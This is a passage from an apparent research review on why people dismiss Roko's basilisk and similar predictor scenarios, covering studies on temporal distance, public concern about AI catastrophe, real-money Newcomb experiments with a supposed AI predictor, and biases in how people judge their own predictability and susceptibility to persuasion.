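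A small effect of time may well be real. *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood) reports a preregistered experiment with 485 students that found an effect of 0.28. The students picked out the date one day or one year ahead and spent a full minute imagining their life then, which probably made the manipulation stronger. But the paper also lists an unpublished experiment with 897 participants that found an effect in the opposite direction.

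The evidence is worse for likelihood. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) had already repeated two of the original experiments with larger samples (115 and 120 participants, up from 20 and 34) and failed to replicate either result.

A separate project, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), avoids any dispute about which studies Calderon's team chose to repeat because it picked 20 published studies at random. It repeated them with samples 2.5 times as large, for a total of 6,513 participants, and 19 failed to replicate. Another commentary on the multi-lab test, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, invites researchers to think about how theories should change as evidence accumulates instead of declaring this one a success or a failure. That is reasonable advice, but with 19 of 20 studies failing to replicate, the theory is too unreliable to explain why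 people ignore the basilisk.

None of this shows that people give distant outcomes their full weight. The participants described how they would lock a door or paint a room, and the main measure did not cover what they feared or would pay to avoid. A person can prefer $100 today to $100 next year while thinking about both equally concretely. The decision weights that people give to small chances also don't depend on how abstractly they think. The likelihood experiment compared a 95 percent chance with a 5 percent chance of something quite ordinary, so people may still think differently about events that strike them as absurd.

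### Does bringing a risk closer make people care?

Another test of the common explanation is to make a distant risk feel closer and see whether people become more concerned. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, did this with a program that uses a language model to help people write a story about their own life under a future policy. In the first of two experiments, some of the 1,007 participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the second, some of the 894 participants wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily life. Other participants read a ready-made story on the same general issue or used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

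Writing the personal story made both risks feel closer than reading the ready-made one did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Support for government action to protect satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for government science funding rose by only 0.16. Compared with unrelated writing, the gain for science funding was 0.10, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

So a risk can feel much closer without people changing their minds about it. Where attitudes did change, Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that closeness explains much of the change. But they could randomly assign only the writing tasks, not the feeling of closeness, so the story may have changed both by making people think harder about the problem. In the science experiment, the effect on attitudes also came mainly from people who knew little about the subject. Most people who hear about the basilisk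 know little about it, so a vivid personal version might change their attitudes more than Roko's abstract argument did.

A more direct test is to vary the date people are given for the outcome. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of their 2,440 American participants that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave the rest no date. If distance in time kept people calm, the 2026 group should have been the most worried.

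Menon and Zhang's results, as described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), hardly support the idea that people discount an outcome because it is distant. Shorter timelines did little to change when people expected jobs to disappear or whether they wanted the government to respond. The effect on worry is less clear, because UC Merced reports both that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious and that only the 2060 date raised worry significantly. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable.

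If they are right, saying a threat is closer can backfire, because it makes the threat seem more urgent but less credible. This would be a particular problem for anyone trying to frighten people with the basilisk. A claim that it will arrive next year is more alarming than one that it will arrive in 2100, but also much easier to reject. However, the study was about losing a job, which people know can happen, and it ran in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away.

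### Concern and credence about AI catastrophe

Researchers have studied one remote scenario, a catastrophe caused by AI, more directly. It is much less strange than the basilisk, since it doesn't require an AI that predicts or punishes anyone, and many experts take it seriously. But it also lies in the future, has never happened and would be enormous, all features that are supposed to make people stop paying attention.

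People who worry little about such a catastrophe may think it unlikely. Or they may think it fairly likely but find it hard to care about, as the explanation from distance would suggest.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) asked about likelihood and impact separately. In the largest of their three experiments, 4,800 Americans rated AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and its benefits. They considered the existential risks much less likely than the immediate harms, but thought the two would have about equal impact if they occurred. This suggests that when people have little concern about existential risks, it is mainly because they think them unlikely.

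This reading has two problems. First, the likelihood question covered the next ten years. In a Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), many respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligent AI to be more than 20 years away. Someone with that view would rate disaster as unlikely within ten years even if they were sure it would come eventually. Second, people rated the impact of a catastrophe for humanity about the same as that of misinformation, which is odd. A scale from 1 to 10 leaves little room above a serious everyday problem, but people may also not have grasped how much larger the catastrophe would be.

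Disagreements among people who have thought about the issue for longer also seem to be about how likely the outcome is. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated human extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about how quickly AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. However, Koçak and colleagues analysed only what the guests said, and few people would tell an interviewer that they don't mind extinction.

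### Why warnings about extinction persuade few people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared warnings that AI could cause extinction with warnings about its other dangers. They work for two advocacy and policy groups, the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, and for Blue State, a commercial campaign agency. They wanted to know how to get the public to demand regulation.

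They showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk scored lowest, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded message could lower its average. This happened to mental health, where a single message about an AI therapist lowered the score considerably.

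The method forces people to rank messages, so a low score doesn't mean nobody cares. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. A person could be quite worried about extinction and still find a message about their children more compelling. The test also did not measure how likely people thought extinction was, so it cannot show whether the messages failed because people disbelieved them.

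Trippenbach and colleagues propose that the public lacks interest because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unrelated to their own experience. Each explanation draws on earlier research, but the message test did not examine any of them, and other evidence supports some better than others.

In two of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who read headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing such a disaster, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. If people reject reminders of death, reading about human extinction should have left their belief in it unchanged or lowered it. The increases are modest, though, and some people may avoid the subject when they aren't paid to read about it. Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss a possible counterexample to their own view, the 1983 film *The Day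 After*, which influenced public opinion about nuclear war despite being full of death. They reply that many viewers could relate the film to their memories of the Second World War. If they are right, unfamiliarity matters more than fear of death.

Menon and Zhang told participants when powerful AI would arrive, and an early date made little difference, though participants may not have believed the date. Underestimating exponential growth might lead people to expect powerful AI later than they should, but these participants had no growth to estimate.

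In The As-If Machine, stories about people's own lives made risks feel closer and sometimes changed their views, which gives some support to the idea about personal experience. But this does not explain why people dismiss the basilisk, which, unlike most warnings about AI, singles out the person who has just heard the argument.

A longer argument can sometimes lead people to consider an outcome more likely. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard book talk by Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event lasted about an hour and included counterarguments. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from about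 50 to about 70 percent.

The medians make the change look larger than it was, because people chose from broad ranges. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates, while none of the 10 self-described experts did and two lowered theirs.

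The attendees started at 50 percent, so they had little in common with people who dismiss the whole idea. Even AI researchers gave a median of only 5 percent in answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey. There was also no control group, and some attendees may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Hoes and Gilardi provide better evidence that people can change their minds about a remote catastrophe, because they assigned the headlines at random and did not rely on people who had chosen to attend a talk about extinction.

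## Do people think their choices can be predicted?

People might dismiss predictor scenarios because they think nobody could predict their choices, a reason unrelated to distance or small probabilities. Newcomb's problem and Roko's basilisk both assume an agent that can predict what a person will do, and someone who rejects that assumption has no need to work through the rest of the scenario.

Experiments provide little evidence that people discount these scenarios because they think their choices can't be predicted. People rate their own futures as less predictable than a friend's, but the gap is small and disappears when the same person rates both. In a paid version of Newcomb's problem, participants thought that an AI they knew nothing about would guess their choice correctly more often than chance, and over 40 percent of them gave up a guaranteed dollar. Those who kept the dollar were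 about as confident in the AI's predictions as those who gave it up.

### Am I less predictable than my roommate?

In *People believe they have more free will than others*, Pronin and Kugler (2010) reported four experiments on how people see their own lives compared with their peers'. In the first, 50 college students rated, on a scale from one to seven, how predictable certain decisions were, such as a choice of major or a future career. They rated their own decisions as about one point less predictable than their roommates', according to Inside Science's *Everyone Thinks Everyone Else Has Less Free Will* (2010). In the next two experiments, 28 restaurant workers and 50 students thought that more paths, good and bad, were open to them than to their peers.

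In their fourth experiment, Pronin and Kugler asked 58 students what would determine their own behavior and a roommate's, on a Saturday night or after college. The students thought their own behavior depended mostly on their intentions and desires, and a roommate's mostly on personality. Someone who thinks this way could accept that a machine might predict other people's behavior from their records, and still expect it to miss the intentions and desires behind their own.

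*Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* (Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first experiment in three preregistered studies with 1,031 participants. In the table, a positive *d* means people rated their own lives as less predictable.

| Sample | Participants | What each person rated | *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 50 | Self or roommate | 1.08 (0.48 to 1.67) |
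| Hong Kong students | 47 | Self or a close other | 0.84 (0.23 to 1.46) |
| US students on MTurk | 126 | Self or a close other | 0.30 (−0.05 to 0.66) |
| US students on Prolific | 424 | Self or a close other | 0.33 (0.14 to 0.52) |
| US students on Prolific | 434 | Both | 0.00 (−0.10 to 0.10) |

The effect held when each person rated only one life, but it was much smaller than in the original study. In the larger Prolific sample of this kind, the average was 3.27 for oneself and 3.58 for someone else. The MTurk result was in the expected direction but did not meet the standard of evidence that Chandrashekar and colleagues had set. The effect came mainly from future events. For past events, such as the choice of university, no sample showed a clear difference.

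When the same people rated both lives, the difference disappeared, and both averaged 3.44. The total of 1,031 excludes another 437 Prolific participants in a mixed-design study, which had a flaw and also did not support the original finding.

Chandrashekar and colleagues reasoned that if people call themselves unpredictable because it flatters them, they should still do so when comparing themselves with a friend. Participants did not, so the more likely explanation is that people thinking only about themselves notice their own changing intentions and forget that other people's intentions change too. If so, people hold the belief that "nothing could predict me" rather weakly, and might give it up if asked whether anything could predict their friends.

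The ratings may be weak evidence of what people think machines could predict, though. A student who calls a future marriage unpredictable may only mean that people are bad at predicting marriages. Choosing a spouse also takes years and depends on whom one meets, whereas a predictor in these scenarios forecasts one decision in a situation it has largely set up.

### A Newcomb task with real money

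Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested such a decision in four preregistered studies with 1,305 people. In the main task, box A held $1 and box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice, that box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take only box B, and that nothing they did could change the contents. Naito and Shirado did not say how accurate the AI was. Participants in the control groups read that a random wheel or generator had determined what was in box B.

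| Study | What supposedly filled box B | Share who one-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | Random wheel | 26.0% |
| 1 | AI | 41.0% |
| 2 (601 people) | Random generator | 15.3% |
| 2 | Random generator, after ten trial draws | 15.3% |
| 2 | AI | 45.0% |
| 2 | AI, after a chat with it | 42.0% |

Naito and Shirado pooled the two studies and calculated that the AI multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95 percent interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the share of people who do something divided by the share who don't, so 45 percent corresponds to odds of 0.82 and 15.3 percent to odds of 0.18. The odds roughly doubled in the first study, and the effect was about twice as strong in the second.

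No AI made any predictions. In Study 1, the program was set to treat everyone in the AI group as a predicted one-boxer, so box B always held $3 and each person who left box A behind lost a dollar. Naito and Shirado put the cost of one-boxing at between 10.7 and 42.9 percent of earnings, based on the 42.9 percent of people in the AI groups who one-boxed. If box B is always full, two-boxers get $4 and one-boxers get $3, so average earnings fall 42.9 cents from $4, or 10.7 percent. If it is always empty, two-boxers get $1 and one-boxers get nothing, so average earnings fall 42.9 cents from $1, or 42.9 percent.

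Naito and Shirado write that over 40 percent of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behavior. That figure is too high, because some participants would presumably have one-boxed without the AI. When a random device filled the box, between 15 and 26 percent of people one-boxed anyway, either by mistake or from an unusual preference. The AI raised one-boxing by 15 percentage points in Study 1 and by 27 to 30 points in Study 2, which is still a large effect for a few sentences of instructions.

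In a chat staged for Study 2, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 spent eight exchanges asking participants about a recent expensive purchase and their attitudes to luck and regret. It then summed up their personality and told them it knew what they would do next. One-boxing was no more common after this chat than when participants only read the words "AI system".

Study 3 used hypothetical stories, so no money depended on the answers. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, and it chose to make the offer only if it predicted that you would not interview anywhere else. You now have to accept or decline an interview with another firm. Across three such stories, 303 participants made the choice that corresponds to one-boxing 10.6 percent of the time when there was no prediction, 26.7 percent when an AI had made one, and 36.6 percent when a human expert had.

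Human experts had a stronger effect, so people were probably not responding to something peculiar to AI. Some participants disliked an AI making such decisions, and a few said they wouldn't want to work for a company that used one. Others seem not to have accepted that the decision was final. One person turned down the second interview to avoid jeopardising the first company's offer, which makes sense only if the offer could still be lost.

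The 201 people in Study 4 played five rounds for money and saw the AI's prediction after each one. The AI always predicted one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the other half. One-boxing held steady in the first group and fell in the second. Still, 30.6 percent of the second group one-boxed in the fifth round, twice the 15.3 percent who had done so with a random generator in Study 2.

Naito and Shirado take this as a sign that people defer to an AI even when its predictions repeatedly fail. Players in the second group who kept taking one box had seen four wrong predictions and earned nothing. But repeated play gives people an ordinary reason to take one box, because they might hope the AI will learn from their choices and fill the box next time. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026), a philosophical analysis by a statistician, excludes repeated play from true Newcomb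 problems for roughly this reason. Players should have lost this hope by the last round, but they might still have taken one box out of habit. Study 4 also had no random control group, so the comparison is with people who played only once.

### Did the one-boxers believe in the predictor?

If people one-box because they think the AI can predict them, one-boxers should believe in its predictive ability more than two-boxers do. Naito and Shirado tested this in Study 2. After choosing but before seeing what was in the box, participants estimated how often the AI would predict the choice they had just made if they played 100 times.

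The average answer was 62.1 without the chat and 62.9 with it. For the random generator it was close to 50, as it should be. So participants thought the AI had some ability to predict them, even in the version without a chat, where it had learned nothing about them. One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar answers.

The average also falls short of what evidential reasoning requires. Let *p* be the probability that the AI predicts correctly, whichever choice a person makes. If an act counts as evidence about the prediction, the expected values in dollars are:

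- One-boxing: 3*p*
- Two-boxing: 1 + 3(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*

One-boxing is better only if 3*p* is greater than 4 − 3*p*, which means *p* must be above two-thirds. At 62 percent, one-boxing is worth $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14, so a participant with the average belief should have taken both boxes on either kind of reasoning. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, with its million-dollar prize, any *p* above 50.05 percent would have been enough to favor one-boxing.

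One-boxers did not report clearly higher accuracy than two-boxers. They should have if the average of 62 percent came from many estimates well below two-thirds and many well above it, since participants with the higher estimates could have had a good evidential reason to one-box.

The question was also slightly wrong for this purpose because it asked only about the AI's accuracy for the choice a person had made, whereas evidential reasoning depends on its accuracy for both choices. If that accuracy is *a* when you one-box and *b* when you two-box, one-boxing is worth 3*a* and two-boxing is worth 1 + 3(1 − *b*), so one-boxing is better only if *a* + *b* is more than four-thirds. A person who thinks the AI predicts one-boxing for nearly everybody would report a high *a*, but their *b* would be low, so they should take both boxes and collect $4.

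Even the belief that the AI beats chance may be less remarkable than it looks. About 56 percent of people in the AI groups of Study 2 took both boxes, so an AI that always predicted two-boxing would have been right about 56 percent of them without any information about them as individuals. Participants may have believed that the AI could predict well what people generally do, but had little insight into them personally.

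Naito and Shirado propose that one-boxing also depends on "internal coherence", their term for how strongly people connect what they finally do with what they expected to do. Someone who thinks "the AI knows what I'm planning, but I can still do something else" has low coherence and takes both boxes. Naito and Shirado added this to a statistical model that mixes causal and evidential reasoning, and estimated coherence at 0.68 for the AI groups and 0.44 for the random ones. But the estimates are so uncertain that the model gives only an 82.6 percent probability that coherence was higher with the AI, which they acknowledge is not decisive. The mixed model also fits the choices only slightly better than a purely evidential one. The claim that AI predictions push people towards evidential reasoning is therefore plausible but unproven.

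Participants' explanations of their choices suggest a messier picture. Naito and Shirado print explanations from six one-boxers in Study 2. One gives textbook evidential reasoning: if the AI was highly accurate, the way to earn the most was to commit to box B. Three of the others tried to outwit the AI. They thought it had judged them to be cautious people who would take the guaranteed dollar, so they did the opposite. This is the wrong response, because box B is empty if the AI expects you to take both. These participants had passed a comprehension check and took the prediction seriously, but no decision theory recommends their choice given what they believed.

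Only two personal traits, willingness to take risks and greater knowledge of AI, were associated with one-boxing. The first fits the idea that some people saw box B as a gamble, and the second means that ignorance of the technology doesn't explain the effect. Beliefs about free will and determinism had no association with the choice. This is evidence against the idea that people ignore predictors because they believe in free will, although the analysis was exploratory.

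Several two-boxers said the prediction had made no difference to them, and one said they would have chosen the same way without the AI. On average, two-boxers rated the AI's ability to guess their choice about as highly as one-boxers did, so they seem to have accepted that it might have predicted them but discounted this when choosing, as a causal reasoner would.

Participants had only a dollar or two at stake, so they could act on a hunch without risking much. They were also choosing between rewards, and the worst outcome was getting no bonus. A threat might make people more anxious to please the predictor, or more defiant. The researchers also vouched for the AI's existence, which nobody can do for the basilisk.

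### Earlier experiments and the effect of wording

In Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), participants had a better reason to one-box than Naito and Shirado's, because they learned how accurate the predictor supposedly was. After the 40 participants had answered several dozen questions, Shafir and Tversky told them that a program developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted what they would do next. Box A held 20 points and box B held 250 or nothing. Shafir and Tversky also told them that 92 percent of earlier participants who took only box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 percent of those who took both.

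On evidential reasoning, one-boxing was worth 230 points (0.92 × 250) and two-boxing was worth 62.5 points (20 + 0.17 × 250). Sixty-five percent of participants one-boxed. The other 35 percent took both boxes, even though the predictor's track record was strong enough to favor one-boxing for anyone who thought it mattered.

Shafir and Tversky attributed one-boxing to how people reason under uncertainty rather than to evidential decision theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by competing, whatever the other does. Shafir and Tversky had found that many people compete when they know the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperate when they don't know it. They argued that people who are uncertain often fail to think through each possibility separately. They called one version of this quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence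 something already settled, without actually believing that it can.

Philosophers dispute whether the experiment was a genuine Newcomb problem. Neal argues that it wasn't, mainly because the program did not exist, the stakes were around a dollar, and participants had little time or incentive to think hard. Participants may also have lacked good reason to believe the stated accuracy applied to them in particular.

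The philosopher Arif Ahmed raised a different objection, which Neal discusses. If participants thought the program worked by detecting their initial inclination, they would already have all the evidence the program had, because they know that inclination themselves. Their final choice would then give them no further evidence about box B, so evidential reasoning would lead them to take both boxes, just as causal reasoning does. Neal agrees that this would follow but sees little reason to think participants believed the program worked that way.

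Many of Neal's complaints apply equally to Naito and Shirado's studies, which also used a fictitious predictor and small sums. These complaints matter a lot for working out which decision theory is right, but less for learning how people react to being told they have been predicted, because a false claim can test that as well as a true one.

Wording is a bigger problem for both purposes. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two online experiments about a game show with a machine that has made 2 million predictions without an error. In the first, 84.8 percent of 99 people made the one-boxing choice, compared with 33.7 percent of 92 people in the second.

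The second experiment recruited people from a different website and added a sentence explaining that the machine gathers its information before the show. It also quizzed participants on what they would win if the machine was wrong, whereas the first had asked only about cases where it was right. Any of these changes could have caused the drop in one-boxing, but the paper favours the quiz as the explanation. Thinking about the cases where the machine is wrong makes it obvious that the money is either in the account or not, whatever one does now. If a few comprehension questions can turn a large majority for one-boxing into a large majority for two-boxing, most people probably have no settled view about predictors.

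Both experiments used hypothetical scenarios and excluded around 70 percent of the people recruited, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. The remaining participants may be unusually careful readers.

The second experiment also asked participants to imagine waking up the next day with no memory of their choice, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. The machine has never been wrong, so someone who learned they had turned down the thousand dollars would almost certainly be a millionaire. Yet 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken the thousand. They may have wanted to be consistent, or they may not have connected their choice with the prediction even when they had nothing left to decide.

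Earlier results vary nearly as much. Of 652 readers who wrote to Scientific American in 1974, 74 percent favoured one box, but they had just read arguments for both sides and chose to write in. In a small study by MacCrimmon and Larsson in 1979, 17 of 19 participants one-boxed. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, by contrast, about 40 percent favoured two boxes and 31 percent favoured one. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* summarises a review by Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein that found the same broad contrast between philosophers and everyone else. Most people who hear about a reliable predictor without special prompting seem willing to accept the premise, so it is harder to attribute the general dismissal of the basilisk to a belief that prediction is impossible.

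### How well can anyone predict an individual's choice?

People who doubt that a machine could predict them may be right. In a few experiments, researchers predicted people's choices in Newcomb's problem better than chance, but far less accurately than the being Nozick imagined, which had never made a mistake.

In *Real-world implementation of Newcomb’s thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale recorded how participants moved a computer mouse while they read about the task and made their decision. They used these movements to predict 73 percent of the choices before participants made them. Shafir and Tversky had no working program, but they later found a simple rule, based on each person's earlier answers, that would have identified 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too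 high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on.

A figure like 73 percent is hard to judge without knowing how many people made each choice. In the last round of Naito and Shirado's fourth study, a program that had no information about anyone and predicted two-boxing for everybody was right about 69 percent of its group. It was right about all of the two-boxers and none of the one-boxers, so its predictions gave no evidence about any particular person. Shafir and Tversky's rule had a similar score but is more impressive, because it did about equally well with two-boxers and one-boxers.

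Mouse movements also have a practical drawback as a basis for prediction. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has to fill the box before the person starts deliberating, but a system that tracks mouse movements can only make its prediction once the person is at the computer and already deciding.

Neal argues that a predictor could do reasonably well without exotic technology by sorting people into groups. Suppose 80 percent of people are in a group where only 5 percent one-box, and the other 20 percent are in a group where 55 percent do. A predictor that guesses the more common choice in each group will correctly predict 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. If it sometimes guesses at random, it can correctly predict 77 percent of both. With the usual prizes of a thousand and a million dollars, evidential reasoning would favor one-boxing even if the predictor were far less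 accurate.

However, such a predictor relies only on what group you are in. If you know your group and how the predictor treats people in it, your own choice gives you no further evidence about the box. Members of the second group should expect the same contents whether they take one box or two. So people who say a machine could predict "people like me" but not "me" are drawing a real distinction that can affect what they should do. Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology.

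Language models are the obvious candidates for predicting people better than crude groupings do. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) uses Shafir and Tversky's Newcomb and prisoner's dilemma tasks to evaluate models that simulate people. The benchmark tests whether a simulated person has stable tendencies and still responds to changes in what they know. Reproducing a group's overall behavior is easier than predicting what each member will do. A model could match Shafir and Tversky's result, with 26 of 40 simulated people taking one box, and still be wrong about as many as 28 of the 40 real participants.

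## Do people think they can be manipulated?

Someone could believe that a machine can predict them and still doubt that it could make them do anything. Roko's AI gains nothing from its threat unless the threat changes how people behave, so a person who feels immune to pressure may see little reason to worry.

Most people think they are harder to influence than others, and they are at least partly wrong. In large experiments in 2025 and 2026, a short conversation with a chatbot moved people's opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale. It is unclear whether believing they are hard to manipulate makes people dismiss the basilisk. Some experiments on advertising suggest that this belief makes them less able to resist persuasion.

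### The third-person effect

In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison coined the term "third-person effect" for people's tendency to think that the media influence others more than themselves. His evidence was four small, informal surveys, but the idea led to a large body of research, which *The Third-Person Effect 40 Years After Davison Penned It* reviews. An early meta-analysis of 32 studies, with 121 estimates, estimated the gap between perceived influence on others and on oneself at *r* = 0.50 (a *d* of roughly 1.2), which is large. The gap was wider in student samples and other non-random samples, so the figure may be too high for the general public.

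The gap depends on whether people would be proud of being influenced. Adolescents think that cigarette advertisements affect others more than themselves, but that anti-smoking advertisements affect themselves more. *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses* reports that people think public service messages influence them slightly more than they influence others (*d* = −0.16, from 33 estimates). *I see a double-edged sword* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,004 Americans, who expected to benefit from ChatGPT's positive influence more than others would. Few people would be proud of giving in to the basilisk's imaginary blackmail, so we would expect them to say that it might work on somebody else.

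The gap might arise because people overestimate how easily others change their minds, or because they underestimate how easily they do so themselves. Douglas and Sutton tested these explanations in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?* (2004) by comparing perceived persuasion with actual persuasion. They used a similar method in *The Hidden Impact of Conspiracy Theories* (2008), in which students read conspiracy theories about the death of Princess Diana and then estimated what they and their classmates had believed beforehand. Another group, which had not read the material, provided a baseline for students' actual beliefs. The readers accurately judged how much their classmates' opinions had changed but underestimated the change in their own.

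### Showing people that they can be fooled

Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, tried to make people better at resisting deceptive advertisements that appealed to authority. Honest advertisements used a real expert on the product, while deceptive ones used someone with no relevant expertise, such as an actor dressed as an expert. In the first of three experiments, a short lesson in telling the two kinds apart made the deceptive advertisements less persuasive and the honest ones more persuasive. In the second, the lesson still had an effect some time later and outside the laboratory.

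The third experiment tested whether people resist deceptive advertising better once they accept that it can fool them. Some participants were only told that they were vulnerable. Others first judged a deceptive advertisement, and the researchers then pointed out that anyone who had found it convincing had fallen for a fake expert. This demonstration produced the most resistance, while the warning alone did little. Apparently, people can agree that advertising fools people in general and still think they are an exception until they see their own mistake.

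Sagarin's experiment complicates the idea that people dismiss the basilisk because they feel invulnerable. The people who resisted best had just learned that they were vulnerable. If the same is true of threats, a person who feels immune to manipulation should be easier for Pascal's mugger to fool than someone who knows they can be fooled. But the basilisk, unlike an advertisement for a painkiller, needs a lot of attention to work, so feeling immune might still protect people by making them lose interest before they have heard the whole argument.

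### The bias blind spot

People also think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Pronin, Lin and Ross first demonstrated it in 2002, in studies of 24 to 91 people. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated the work with 969 people. Participants read descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for successes and blaming failures on circumstances. They rated from one to nine how strongly they showed each bias, and how strongly the average student or the average American did.

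| Sample | Participants | Own bias | Others' bias | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong students | 45 | 5.60 | 6.35 | −0.68 |
| US adults on MTurk | 303 | 4.64 | 5.78 | −0.93 |
| US adults on MTurk | 621 | 4.69 | 6.48 | −1.29 |

The combined effect was −1.00 (95 percent interval −1.33 to −0.67), slightly larger than the original −0.86. Other researchers had much less success replicating Pronin and Kugler's finding about predictability.

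Most participants did not admit to a bias even after being told about it. In the largest sample, participants compared their personality with the average American's and mostly rated themselves as better. Chandrashekar and colleagues then explained that people tend to do this, and asked whether objective measures would match their ratings. Only 18 percent said they had rated themselves too favorably. The rest thought their ratings were accurate or too modest.

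The leading explanation is that people judge themselves by introspection and others by behavior. Someone who wonders whether an advertisement influenced them will search their own thoughts. They will find reasons for liking the product but are unlikely to find the influence, because most influence leaves no trace that a person can notice. They can't inspect a neighbor's thoughts, so they judge by what they can see, which is that the neighbor watched a car advertisement and then bought the car. Similarly, according to an article in The Psychologist, people know that the smell of fresh cookies weakens willpower and that crowds pressure people to conform, but they tend to exempt themselves.

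Two other explanations are that people believe they see the world objectively, and that they like to think well of themselves. Pronin and colleagues tried to rule out vanity by also asking about procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. These are unflattering too, but people can easily notice them in themselves. If introspection is the cause, the gap between self and others should be smaller for these shortcomings than for biases. The original study found no clear gap for them. The replication found one (*d* = −0.34), so vanity probably plays some part, but this gap was much smaller than the one for biases, as expected if introspection is the cause.

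If this account is right, people may dismiss a manipulative scenario even if they have little confidence in their willpower. They notice no urge to send money to a future AI and conclude that the argument has not influenced them. That conclusion is probably correct for most people, but they would reach the same conclusion if the argument had influenced them in a way they could not detect.

Participants who believed more strongly in their own free will also tended to have a larger blind spot, but the correlations were weak (0.17 to 0.22) and do not show that the belief causes the blind spot. In Naito and Shirado's experiments, beliefs about free will were not associated with one-boxing, so these beliefs may affect how people describe themselves more than how they respond to a predictor.

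### Control over beliefs

People claim less control over their own beliefs than they grant to others, although the results so far might suggest the opposite. *People Judge Others to Have More Voluntary Control Over Beliefs* (Cusimano and Goodwin, 2020) reports seven studies in which people thought others could change their beliefs more easily than they could change their own. *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs* (Dolan, 2020) reports that more than 3,500 people took part in these studies. The beliefs included whether God exists and whether social media has been bad for dating. The difference appeared even when the other person was a best friend or romantic partner, or held exactly the same belief.

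This again seems to depend on what information people have access to. Participants tended to cite evidence and arguments for their own beliefs, and it is hard to stop believing something while considering the evidence for it. When they thought about someone else, they relied more on general ideas such as "anyone can choose to believe anything". Cusimano told Dolan that people's sense of having little control over their own beliefs is probably closer to the truth.

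People who think their beliefs come from evidence may assume that only better evidence could change them. The basilisk is an argument with no evidence behind it, so they can easily feel safe from it. But in Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging," Pascal hands over his wallet even though he doesn't believe the mugger's promise.

### Unrealistic optimism

Someone might also accept that a threat is real but expect it to affect other people. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*, Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events, such as owning a home, and less likely to experience bad ones, such as a heart attack. In a second study, reading other students' reasons for expecting good or bad outcomes reduced this optimism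 but did not eliminate it. The students may not have considered before that their classmates also had reasons to expect things to go well.

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events: A Cautionary Note*, showed that results like these can arise even if nobody is biased. Suppose a disease will affect 5 percent of people, and everyone already knows whether they will get it. The average risk is 5 percent. For 95 percent of people, the true risk is 5 points below average, and for the other 5 percent it is 95 points above. These differences cancel out exactly. But researchers usually ask for an answer on a short scale, for example from −3 ("much less likely than average") to +3 ("much more likely"). If the healthy majority answer −1 and the unlucky few answer +3, the average is

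0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 3 = −0.80

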